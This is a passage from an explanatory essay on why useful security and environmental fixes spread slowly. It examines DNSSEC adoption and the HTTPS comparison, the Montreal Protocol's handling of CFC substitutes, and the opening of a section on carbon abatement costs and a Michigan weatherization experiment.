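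Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of these remedies to bring widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they weren't sure how quickly. Several have since been tried. The United States now requires signatures on .gov names, and good free software exists. Engineers also designed an attractive bundle called DANE, published in 2012, which lets an owner put a website's encryption key in its signed DNS records. Browser makers never adopted it, because browsers already relied on a different system for checking keys.

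The remedies have had disappointing results so far, but these results don't refute the model. The pushes may have been too small, or M may be below c for most owners.

### What signing did to half a million users

By 2013, domain owners could find out what they would gain or lose by signing. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) counted both the users whom signatures protected and those they cut off. Even when the signatures are correct, some users lose access because faulty equipment between them and the site can't handle signed answers.

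The team placed an ad through an online advertising network, with a script that made the viewer's browser try to load tiny images from 27 domains. One domain was unsigned, one was correctly signed, and 25 had various faults in their signatures, to imitate tampering or mistakes. A browser behind a properly validating resolver should load only the images from the first two domains. The team bought 10,000 showings every two hours for a week and got usable results from 529,294 browsers.

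The images failed to load 0.78% of the time from the unsigned domain, 1.01% from the correctly signed one and 2.66% from the badly signed ones. Bad signatures stopped fewer than 3% of users, so signing protected very few people. Correct signatures also cut off about 0.22% of users who could otherwise have reached the site.

Lian and colleagues summarize this as roughly one user cut off for every ten protected. Excluding people who also couldn't load correctly signed images leaves 1.66% of users protected, or between seven and eight for each one cut off. An owner who signed would immediately lose the 0.22% of users who were cut off, while the protected users would benefit only if someone attacked. On these numbers, signing was worthwhile for the owner only if the expected harm from forgery, per protected user, was more than about 13% of the harm from losing a user altogether (0.22/1.66), which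 seems unlikely for most sites.

The correctly signed domain failed significantly more often than the unsigned one only in the Asia-Pacific region. Most of the extra failures occurred because signed answers are larger. DNS normally sends short messages by a fast method, but answers that are too long must go by a slower one that some equipment handles badly. Lookups of the correctly signed domain failed 6.0% of the time by the slower method and 0.67% by the usual one. The team also found 49 resolvers that did significantly worse with the signed domain, 45 of which belonged to one internet provider. A site with few visitors from the Asia-Pacific region had little to lose by signing, and the global failure rate might have fallen noticeably if a few operators had repaired their systems.

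The differences are small enough for measurement problems to matter. Unexplained quirks in Chrome and Firefox changed failure rates by about as much as the effects the researchers were looking for. But the script loaded the images in random order, which should have spread those quirks across signed and unsigned domains. The Asia-Pacific result is also statistically very strong.

Comcast, an American internet provider, had turned on validation for its residential customers by January 2012. The experiment reached 582 of its users. Their failure rate was 0.17%, or one user, for both unsigned and correctly signed domains. For badly signed domains it was 92.6%, or 98.7% excluding those who had chosen another company's resolver. Comcast had protected nearly all its customers from forged answers for signed names, apparently without cutting anyone off.

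### How widely people use it now

Validation has spread much further than signing because one provider can turn on validation for millions of people. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation at 36% in 2025 and secure delegation at 7%. A domain has secure delegation when it is signed and the level above it confirms its key. In late 2026, about 40% of users had resolvers that protected them from bad signatures.

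CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) argues that the validation figure mostly reflects which resolver an internet provider chose, and that the 7% figure is a better measure of what domain owners do. People often quote the validation figure as if it were DNSSEC's adoption rate.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the name is signed and the user's resolver validates the signature. In 2024, about a third of users had validating resolvers, and about 3.2% of the queries reaching a large public resolver run by Cloudflare were for signed names. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, multiplied these shares to estimate that validation takes place in about 1% of lookups. His estimate assumes that people with validating resolvers look up signed names no more often than anyone else. That is probably wrong, because validating resolvers and signed names are common in the same few countries,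 so the true share may be somewhat higher.

The 3.2% is low because the most popular names are unsigned. As of 2024, the unsigned names included the main ones that Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and TikTok use to deliver content. In a scan of the million most popular domains, 9.4% had valid signatures.

Technical skill doesn't seem to explain which organizations sign their domains. For the CircleID article, Ramil Mastiyev checked 905 domains in twelve sectors in 2026. He found signatures on 34% of government domains outside the US mandate, 25% in financial services, 20% among the largest cloud companies and 3% among sports brands. He picked the domains by hand, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, but the largest cloud companies surprisingly ranked only fifth.

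Companies that sell domain names are called *registrars*. Those accredited by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, must offer DNSSEC to their customers. But CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It* (2026) reports that only 9.46% of 698 accredited registrars had it on their own domains.

### Why some countries are far ahead

SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl registry, reports in *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* that 62% of .nl names are signed, against about 5% of .com names in 2024. Nearly 60% of the DNS traffic reaching SIDN's servers comes from validating resolvers, so DNSSEC is in use on both the signing and the validating side.

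SIDN paid registrars to sign domain names. A registrar that also runs its customers' DNS service can sign thousands of names with the same software and send the fingerprints to the registry itself. The customers don't have to do anything or know what DNSSEC is. The payment gave the party that could sign most cheaply a reason to act before any customer asked. This is the subsidy in Ozment and Schechter's list, paid to an intermediary. The Dutch figures don't show how much of the result came from the money, since enthusiasm among local engineers and providers may have mattered too.

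Signing is much harder when one company registers the name and another runs its DNS service. *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), by ICANN's security advisory committee (SSAC), describes what the owner has to do. The DNS company signs the records and displays several technical values on a web page. The owner has to find them, work out which ones the registrar wants, and copy them into the registrar's form. The registrar then forwards them to the registry. Every combination of companies has its own forms, and some registrars have no form. At one large DNS company, 40% of attempts to set up DNSSEC failed, according to a 2017 paper by Taejoong Chung and colleagues that the committee cites. Many owners see no reason to start, because the name already works without DNSSEC.

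Even after DNSSEC is working, owners may have to copy the fingerprint again whenever certain keys change or they move to a different DNS company. If the registry publishes the new fingerprint too early or too late, nobody using a validating resolver can reach the site.

About ten country registries have automated this step, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic. The DNS company publishes the fingerprint it wants the registry to list in the domain's own records. The registry scans for new fingerprints, typically once a day, checks that the domain's existing key has signed them, and updates its records. A newly signed domain has no trusted key yet, so for the first request the registry can rely on signed records under the DNS company's own domain. A recent addition lets the DNS company notify the registry of a change so that it doesn't have to wait for the next scan.

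Most of the registries that automate this are in European countries where signing and validation are already common. Automation probably helped, but registries keen on DNSSEC may also have been more likely to automate, so we can't tell from the comparison how much difference automation made.

### Why .com is waiting

The biggest potential gain is in .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42% of all domain names. If the signed share of .com rose from about 5% to the Dutch level of 62%, the worldwide share would rise from 7% to about 31%.

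A country registry can decide for itself to automate, but the registries for generic endings such as .com and .org need ICANN's approval for technical changes like this, because ICANN has to make sure the changes don't destabilize the system. The early country registries had also settled details differently, such as which checks to run and whom to notify. APNIC says these small differences held up automation for the generic endings.

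ICANN's security committee recommended supporting automation in August 2024, and the board adopted its recommendations in September 2025. The engineers who write internet standards published common rules in July 2026. On October 12, 2026, ICANN opened a public consultation on the safeguards, with comments due by November 23. CircleID's *ICANN Opens Consultation on Security Requirements for DNSSEC DS Automation* explains that the result will inform a fast-track approval process for registries that want to automate.

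ICANN based the consultation on a safety assessment by the consulting firm Interisle. *Ein Gutachten hält die automatische Pflege von DS-Einträgen bei gTLDs für sicher*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, reports that Interisle found no major risks but set seven firm requirements. For example, the registry must check that a new fingerprint matches the domain's keys, and it must query all of the domain's servers and stop if their answers differ.

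Registrars must be able to turn the automation off for all their names, which could limit its effect. Approval also wouldn't require any registry to automate. But some large DNS companies, such as Cloudflare and GoDaddy, already publish the records the system needs, so many names could benefit soon after a registry starts.

Mastiyev thinks the wait is reasonable because a mistake at .com could make a huge number of sites unreachable at once, though two years is a long time to approve something that works in Switzerland.

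The root's own key was due to change on October 11, the day before the consultation opened. Every validating resolver needs the current key to validate anything. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes the replacement as a multi-year project by ICANN and Verisign, the company that runs .com. SIDN says almost all validating resolvers can now pick up a new root key automatically, but a Domain Brief headline in August warned that nobody knew exactly who was ready.

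### Is DNSSEC worth it?

Huston suspects that DNSSEC has failed because it isn't worth the effort. In a 2024 APNIC article, he asks whether everyone should drop it, though he admits to being deliberately provocative.

His argument rests on a comparison with HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. An HTTPS site sends the browser a *certificate*, a signed statement that a key belongs to a name. Companies and nonprofits called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the name. If a forged DNS answer sends a user to the wrong machine, that machine can't produce a valid certificate for the right name, and the browser warns the user. DNSSEC verifies that the address is correct, while HTTPS verifies that the browser has reached the right site, whatever its address, and also encrypts the connection. Huston considers the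 HTTPS check more useful for someone visiting a website.

He also thinks DNSSEC puts the burden on the wrong parties. Registries, DNS companies and internet providers have to do extra work, but most of the benefit goes to others. A browser usually can't tell whether the resolver validated an answer, so it has to check the site's certificate anyway. With HTTPS, the site and its visitors bear most of the burden and get the benefit.

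In terms of Ozment and Schechter's model, Huston claims that M is less than c for most owners. If he is right, better coordination wouldn't help, and much of the gap between 7% and 100% would not be a failure to adopt a worthwhile fix. The behavior of the largest companies supports him. Their engineers understand DNSSEC well, yet the companies have left their main names unsigned.

Edward Lewis, who was on the team that first designed DNSSEC in the 1990s, agrees in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) that the economics are bad, but he also blames the design. Servers were so insecure then that the team wanted domain owners to keep their private keys on computers with no network connection and prepare every signature in advance. That makes it awkward to answer questions about names that don't exist, because nobody can sign a separate denial for every possible name beforehand. The team also expected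 DNSSEC to spread upward from individual owners, but it has spread down from the root. Over 90% of the domains near the top are signed, compared with fewer than 10% of those lower down. Lewis wants engineers to treat the low numbers as criticism of the design and to ask the operators who declined DNSSEC why they did.

Others think Huston undervalues what DNSSEC protects. SIDN and several commenters on his article point out that HTTPS depends on DNS. To check that an applicant controls a name, a certificate authority often looks up a DNS record or fetches a web page. An attacker who forges the DNS answer the authority receives can get a genuine certificate for someone else's site, and browsers will accept it. DNSSEC signatures can prevent this if the authority validates them. DNSSEC also helps protect email, because DANE, which relies on it, can stop an attacker from diverting messages or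 removing their encryption between mail servers. Google and Microsoft have set up DNSSEC-protected mail servers, even though their main domain names are unsigned.

The point about certificates also weakens the argument from the 1% figure. A single lookup by a certificate authority can matter more than millions of lookups by browsers, because if the authority is fooled, every visitor could later be fooled too.

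Huston answers that domain owners have heard such arguments for decades and still haven't signed their domains. Another commenter, Dave Taylor, adds that criminals do well without attacking DNS, so protecting it wouldn't trouble them. Ozment and Schechter noticed in 2006 that attackers had easier targets, though they hoped to have DNSSEC in place before that changed.

Huston seems mostly right about ordinary web browsing, where HTTPS already catches nearly everything that DNSSEC would. The case for signing is much stronger for email and issuing certificates. So the adoption gap is probably real, but much smaller than the 93% of names that lack a secure delegation.

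### How HTTPS spread

HTTPS was once in a similar position. In 2006, a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and the site owner had to install it by hand. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but this didn't lead the rest of the web to adopt it. Fewer than 300,000 certificates existed in total, while .com alone had 40 million names.

In 2015, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates. Software on the web server requests the certificate, proves that it controls the name, installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. In 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labeling every page without HTTPS "Not secure", which led visitors to ask site owners why they hadn't switched. By 2024, Cloudflare's data showed HTTPS in over 97% of web requests. The fairest DNSSEC comparison is the 3.2% of queries that are for signed names,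 since both figures measure use rather than the number of sites.

ICANN's security committee sees a close parallel between DNSSEC and HTTPS. Website owners used to skip HTTPS because it was a lot of work and pages loaded without it, and the committee credits automation with persuading them to adopt it. APNIC likewise presents automated fingerprint updates as a way to copy Let's Encrypt, which automated HTTPS certificates.

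The parallel with Let's Encrypt is incomplete. Browsers could already check certificates in 2015, so a site that got one immediately protected its visitors. A newly signed domain still doesn't protect the roughly 60% of users whose resolvers don't check DNSSEC signatures. Browsers also don't show whether a domain uses DNSSEC, so visitors put no pressure on the owner to adopt it. And Let's Encrypt could serve sites under almost any top-level domain, while automating DNSSEC requires work by each registry or its registrars.

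Free certificates and the warnings arrived within about three years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the growth in HTTPS. DNSSEC offers a little evidence that convenience isn't enough. APNIC says the tools have improved enormously, yet signing has kept growing at the same slow pace. But owners of .com names still often have to copy the fingerprint by hand, so nobody has yet tried full automation where most of the names are.

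### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

Another internet security upgrade has to happen before the danger it prevents arrives. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for *post-quantum* methods, which should resist such a computer. Organizations already had a selfish reason to switch, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. Some of the change needed no effort from users, since Chrome turned on a post-quantum method by default in 2024 for connections to any site that also supported it. But replacing cryptography throughout a large organization takes a lot of work, and the threat looked distant.

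Governments have set deadlines to try to create urgency. In 2022, the US National Security Agency published CNSA 2.0, a timetable that requires the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum methods in stages, finishing in the 2030s. Britain's cybersecurity agency has set 2035 as the target for organizations to finish. A deadline raises p in the adoption rule, though the British one is guidance and not law.

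Moving early also carries a risk, because people have had less time to look for flaws in the new methods. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, which NIST had been considering as a standard. Chrome guards against such flaws by combining a post-quantum method with an older one, so an attacker would have to break both. Evidence that the old methods are weak also favors switching, because it raises both b and p, though it doesn't make the new methods cheaper or easier to use.

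DNSSEC will also need quantum-resistant signatures, and it isn't ready for them. CircleID's *IETF 127* reports that internet engineers were still examining alternatives in November 2026. Size is a serious difficulty, because a common type of DNSSEC signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420. Larger signatures make DNS answers longer, and long answers cut off most of the users who lost access in Lian and colleagues' experiment.

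## Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and they later tightened the treaty into an almost complete ban. A country that gives up CFCs, like an owner who signs a domain name with DNSSEC, misses much of the benefit unless others act too. Unlike DNSSEC, though, the substitutes for CFCs spread almost everywhere. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

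### How CFCs destroy ozone

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so over several years it drifts up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then bonds with the one the chlorine took, and the chlorine can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Over Antarctica, icy clouds help turn those compounds back into reactive chlorine, so ozone disappears much faster there each spring. Halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, contain bromine, which destroys ozone even more effectively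 than chlorine.

With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

The stability that makes CFCs dangerous also made them useful. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they were cheap. Refrigerator makers adopted them from 1928 to replace toxic or flammable coolants. Other companies later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and to clean microchips.

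Spray cans were easy to change, because a pump or another gas could do the same job. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a chemical that behaved much like a CFC but had less chlorine, and chemists knew which compounds to try. CFC-12, a common coolant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine and doesn't destroy ozone.

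Patents on possible substitutes go back to the 1930s, and companies were already making one of them, HCFC-22, on a large scale before the Montreal Protocol. But for most of the candidates, companies still had to find out how toxic the chemical was, how to make it cheaply and how to adapt existing equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was still assessing the safety of substitutes after the treaty took effect in 1989, according to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress.

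### From spray cans to the ozone hole

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) contrasts the public response in the United States, which then used nearly half of the world's CFCs, with that in Europe. American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978, the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential sprays, and American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95%, at very little cost. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, meanwhile argued that the ozone hypothesis was speculative and lobbied against stricter rules.

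The other uses were much harder to change. EPA proposed a freeze on them in 1980, but industry blocked it. Manufacturers began researching substitutes in the late 1970s but ended most of that work around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and few customers would pay that much for a coolant when most of the benefit went to other people. The new Reagan administration was also hostile to regulation.

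European governments thought the science was too weak to justify the expense. Britain was especially reluctant because it exported CFCs and was home to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. European companies signed voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as a source of CFCs. From 1983, the US government asked other countries to ban CFC sprays too. Such bans would have protected Americans at almost no extra cost to them.

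In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. In 1986, a detailed review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization warned of large losses if CFC use kept growing. That year DuPont came out in favor of an international freeze. Sunstein suggests it did so because it was making progress on substitutes, CFCs weren't very profitable, and it probably expected to do better than foreign rivals in a market for new chemicals. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join, because otherwise production could move to those that didn't.

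The United States entered the negotiations seeking a 95% cut, while the European Community wanted a freeze. Some of Reagan's officials opposed deep cuts, but he unexpectedly overruled them. He had twice had skin cancer removed, which may have influenced him. In September 1987, 24 nations signed the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. They agreed to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998.

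In early March 1988, DuPont still didn't plan to stop making CFCs, and its chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. On March 15, a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production.

### Did the substitutes or the treaty come first?

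One popular explanation for the treaty's success is that companies already had substitutes. Sunstein leans this way, saying that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safer chemicals and that the agreement was largely in their interest. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, thought instead that the treaty had pushed industry in directions that seemed impossible two years earlier.

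Dugoua tested these accounts by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. She compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number wasn't growing. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier history, gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%.

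Patents on substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua would expect an immediate burst if companies had kept finished substitutes secret until the treaty created a market for them. Secrecy would also have been risky, because a competitor might have patented the substitute first. Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the rise either, since patents grew about as much for substitutes that don't go into consumer appliances.

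The effect of the treaty is harder to separate from the effect of the science, because the NASA panel's report and DuPont's announcement came only six months after the signing. By 1989, companies might have expected strict rules even without a treaty. Dugoua's results are strong evidence that companies did most of the research once they expected regulation, but weaker evidence that this particular treaty was needed to prompt it.

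The popular explanation is still partly right. Companies could make large cuts just by recycling CFCs or using them more carefully, and HCFC-22 could replace them in some foams. This made a 50% cut look achievable in 1987. A complete phase-out looked much more expensive, because refrigeration and air conditioning needed chemicals that nobody had yet developed for those uses. Dugoua concludes that each agreement led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made a stricter agreement possible.

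### How the treaty changed incentives

The phase-out dates gave companies a reason to invest in expensive substitutes, because CFCs would become scarce on a known schedule and customers would have to buy something else. The limits were permanent, so the new market would last. The same rules applied to competing producers in every industrialized member country, so a company that switched to substitutes was less likely to lose customers to one that kept selling CFCs.

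Producers in countries outside the treaty could still have undercut those inside it. The treaty therefore banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with nonmembers. It also limited each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country couldn't meet its target by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals.

The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that, with trade limits, every country prefers to be a member if enough others are. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10 units but loses it 0.2 units of trade for each member. It would stay out if there were 30 members, because it would lose only 6 units, but join if there were 60, because it would lose 12. In the adoption rule, p rises with n, so the negotiators had in effect created a tipping point like the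 one in Ozment and Schechter's model. The treaty also couldn't take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to start alone.

Members never had to impose the trade ban on a country for staying out. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett argues that the threat worked because it was believable. Members didn't want CFC production to move abroad, so they would have carried it out. The treaty also raised the possibility of banning goods made *with* CFCs, such as microchips, but experts found this impractical. (That difficulty is much greater for carbon, since making almost anything emits some.)

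Poorer countries had less reason to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of the world's CFCs. Skin cancer is also less of a threat to people with dark skin. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years to comply, but India and China stayed out. In 1990, members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

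Barrett thinks the payments and the trade ban worked well together. The payments ensured that poorer countries lost nothing by joining, and the ban penalized them for staying out. But payments alone don't solve free riding, because each rich country would like the others to pay. Rich countries had contributed over $2.5 billion by 2009. The treaty's technical advisers are still assessing how much the fund needs for 2027 to 2029 (TEAP, 2026).

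The original targets turned out to be too weak. In December 1987, the EPA's administrator said they would keep the ozone layer from deteriorating further. The NASA panel's findings three months later made that look far too optimistic. The treaty required regular reviews of the science and available technology, and had a procedure for tightening the limits. Members agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Experts from the affected industries helped judge what was feasible. Their involvement could have weakened the targets, but it also meant a company with a good substitute could get a competitor's older product banned.

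### Did it pay to act alone?

EPA estimated what the United States would gain from the treaty, and what it would gain by making the same cuts while other countries did nothing. Sunstein takes the figures from a book by Barrett. They are in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All members act | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
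| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these numbers, the country's benefits from acting alone would have been 65 times its costs. In the adoption rule, b was much greater than c for the country as a whole, even with n and p at zero.

If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. EPA projected that the world would lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if only the United States made cuts, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, the projected losses were 50%, 49% and 1.2%. The estimated benefit to Americans was $3,575 billion under the treaty and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. Other countries' cuts were therefore worth about $2.2 trillion to Americans, roughly a thousand times what all rich countries had paid into the fund by 2009.

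EPA's estimated benefits came mainly from preventing over five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. Most of these people hadn't been born in 1987, so the total depends heavily on how much weight EPA gave to the distant future. A later global estimate, which Sunstein bases on a Canadian study, puts benefits at about $1.1 trillion and costs at $235 billion. That ratio is less than 5 to 1, compared with 170 to 1 in EPA's figures for the treaty, partly because the later estimate stops at 2060. The exact ratios aren't very trustworthy, but EPA would have had to overstate the benefits 65-fold for the costs of unilateral action to exceed them, and the actual costs turned out lower than EPA expected.

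The United States had done little about refrigerators and air conditioners before 1987, partly because a country doesn't make decisions as one party. Producers and their customers would have paid for the cuts, while the benefits would have gone to everyone, including people not yet born. EPA also hadn't finished estimating the costs and benefits. *Statement of Eileen Claussen* (1987), testimony prepared for the Senate that May, described the agency staff's analysis as preliminary, and the final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) came almost a year after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

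Sunstein nevertheless thinks cost-benefit analysis did much to shape American policy. He quotes a participant who called a study by the president's economic advisers a major break in the argument within the administration. Pielke (2012) published a rebuttal on his blog that calls this an attempt to rewrite the history of ozone politics. The chronology somewhat supports the rebuttal. The United States was already seeking near-elimination of CFCs when its officials began fighting over the economics, so the study probably did more to defend the policy than to create it.

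Sunstein also concludes that protecting the ozone layer wasn't a standard *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does best by refusing to cooperate even though all would gain from cooperating. Barrett lists it among the problems that at least resemble one. They can both be right, because countries were in different positions. The United States had good reason to cut ozone-depleting chemicals even if it acted alone, but European governments would offer only a freeze, and many poorer countries needed payment.

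### Illegal CFC-11

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, and his colleagues reported that someone seemed to be making CFC-11 again, a chemical once used mainly to make foam. The decline in its concentration in the air had slowed by about half after 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production for about a decade and leaks from old foam should have dwindled. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably in the north, and readings in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

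Reporters from the New York Times and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded high levels of the gas when the wind blew from that region, and the team used weather models to locate the source.

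The treaty's trade limits couldn't prevent this, because a factory could sell illegal CFC-11 to nearby foam makers without anything crossing a border. Air measurements revealed what national production reports had not, because they don't depend on honest reporting. China increased inspections and shut down illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the rise, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring stations nearby.

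The monitoring that exposed the problem may be weakening. The WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

A larger leak is legal because the treaty allows companies to make ozone-depleting chemicals as *feedstock* (ingredients for other products), on the assumption that hardly any would escape. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of production escapes, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. Feedstock use is also growing. If the leaks continue at this rate, they could delay recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by about seven years.

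### Recovery, and the trouble with the substitutes

WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that the ozone layer was recovering. If countries keep to the Montreal Protocol, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

The ozone hole varies too much with the weather for one year to show the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles on September 18, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to the weather and says long-term recovery is still on track.

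The substitute HCFCs still destroy some ozone, so the Montreal Protocol phases them out too, and many companies replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009, Barrett proposed adding HFCs to the treaty. Its members did so in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which should prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to estimates cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

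The phase-down is at an early stage in much of the world. Most rich countries have had to keep HFC consumption at least 40% below their baseline since 2024, and the required cut rises to 70% in 2029 and 85% in 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024 and must make their first cut, of 10%, in 2029. India and several other hot countries don't have to freeze until 2028.

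One of the gases, HFC-23, is a by-product of making HCFC-22. Factories can capture and destroy it, and the Kigali Amendment requires them to do so as far as practicable. Yet atmospheric measurements in 2018 showed record-high emissions, although national reports implied they should have nearly disappeared. The treaty's technical advisers examined HFC-23 emissions again in September 2026.

Limits on new HFCs also don't cover those already in use, which escape when equipment leaks or is scrapped carelessly. The advocacy group IGSD expects fluorinated gases with the warming effect of 61 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to enter the market by 2050 (*Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer*, 2026). Technicians could keep much of this gas out of the air by fixing leaks and recovering it from old equipment.

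## Cutting carbon and methane emissions

Carbon dioxide and methane cause most human-caused warming, and people already know many ways to emit less of both. Some of these cuts appear to save money for whoever makes them, so it is puzzling that anyone passes them up. Others cost the party making them more than it gets back, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

### Cuts with a negative cost

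Analysts compare ways of cutting emissions with a *marginal abatement cost curve*. For each measure, they estimate

cost per tonne = (yearly cost of the investment − yearly savings) / tonnes avoided per year

They then draw a bar for each measure, with the cheapest on the left. A bar's height is the cost per tonne, and its width is the number of tonnes the measure could avoid. Measures with bars below zero save more than they cost.

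Suppose insulation costs $1,000, lasts 16 years, and each year saves $100 of gas and avoids half a tonne of carbon dioxide. If the owner borrows at 3%, the investment costs about $80 a year, so the owner gains $20 a year and the cost per tonne avoided is −$40. At 10%, the investment costs about $128 a year, and the cost per tonne is $56. The interest rate alone can therefore determine whether a measure saves or loses money.

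The curve's ranking of measures with negative costs is also unreliable. A measure that saves $100 and avoids one tonne of emissions has a cost of −$100 per tonne. Another that saves $100 and avoids ten tonnes has a cost of −$10 per tonne, so it looks worse on the curve, though it is clearly better.

Curves like these usually show many home improvements with costs below zero, yet most people don't make them. Economists call this the *energy-efficiency gap* and offer several explanations. A landlord who pays for a new furnace gets little back if the tenant pays the heating bill. Some owners can't borrow cheaply, and others never think about their insulation. The curves may also leave out the trouble involved, such as paperwork or a week with builders in the house. Engineers may have overstated the savings.

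These explanations call for different responses. Loans could help with scarce capital, and building standards could get around landlords and inattention. But if the hidden costs are large or the savings are small, people may be right to refuse, in which case there is no adoption gap.

### The Michigan experiment

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) used a randomized experiment to test the projected savings from a US government program that pays for insulation, draft-proofing and new furnaces in the homes of poor families. An auditor enters details of each house into a computer model, and the program pays only for measures whose predicted savings exceed their cost. In Michigan, the average home got about $5,150 of work at no charge.

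The researchers couldn't stop eligible families from applying, so they randomly chose about a quarter of some 30,000 households and encouraged them to apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 house visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, most of them automated. They helped people with the forms and sometimes drove them to the program's offices.

About 6% of the encouraged households got the improvements, compared with less than 1% of the others. The encouragement cost more than $1,000 for each extra home improved.

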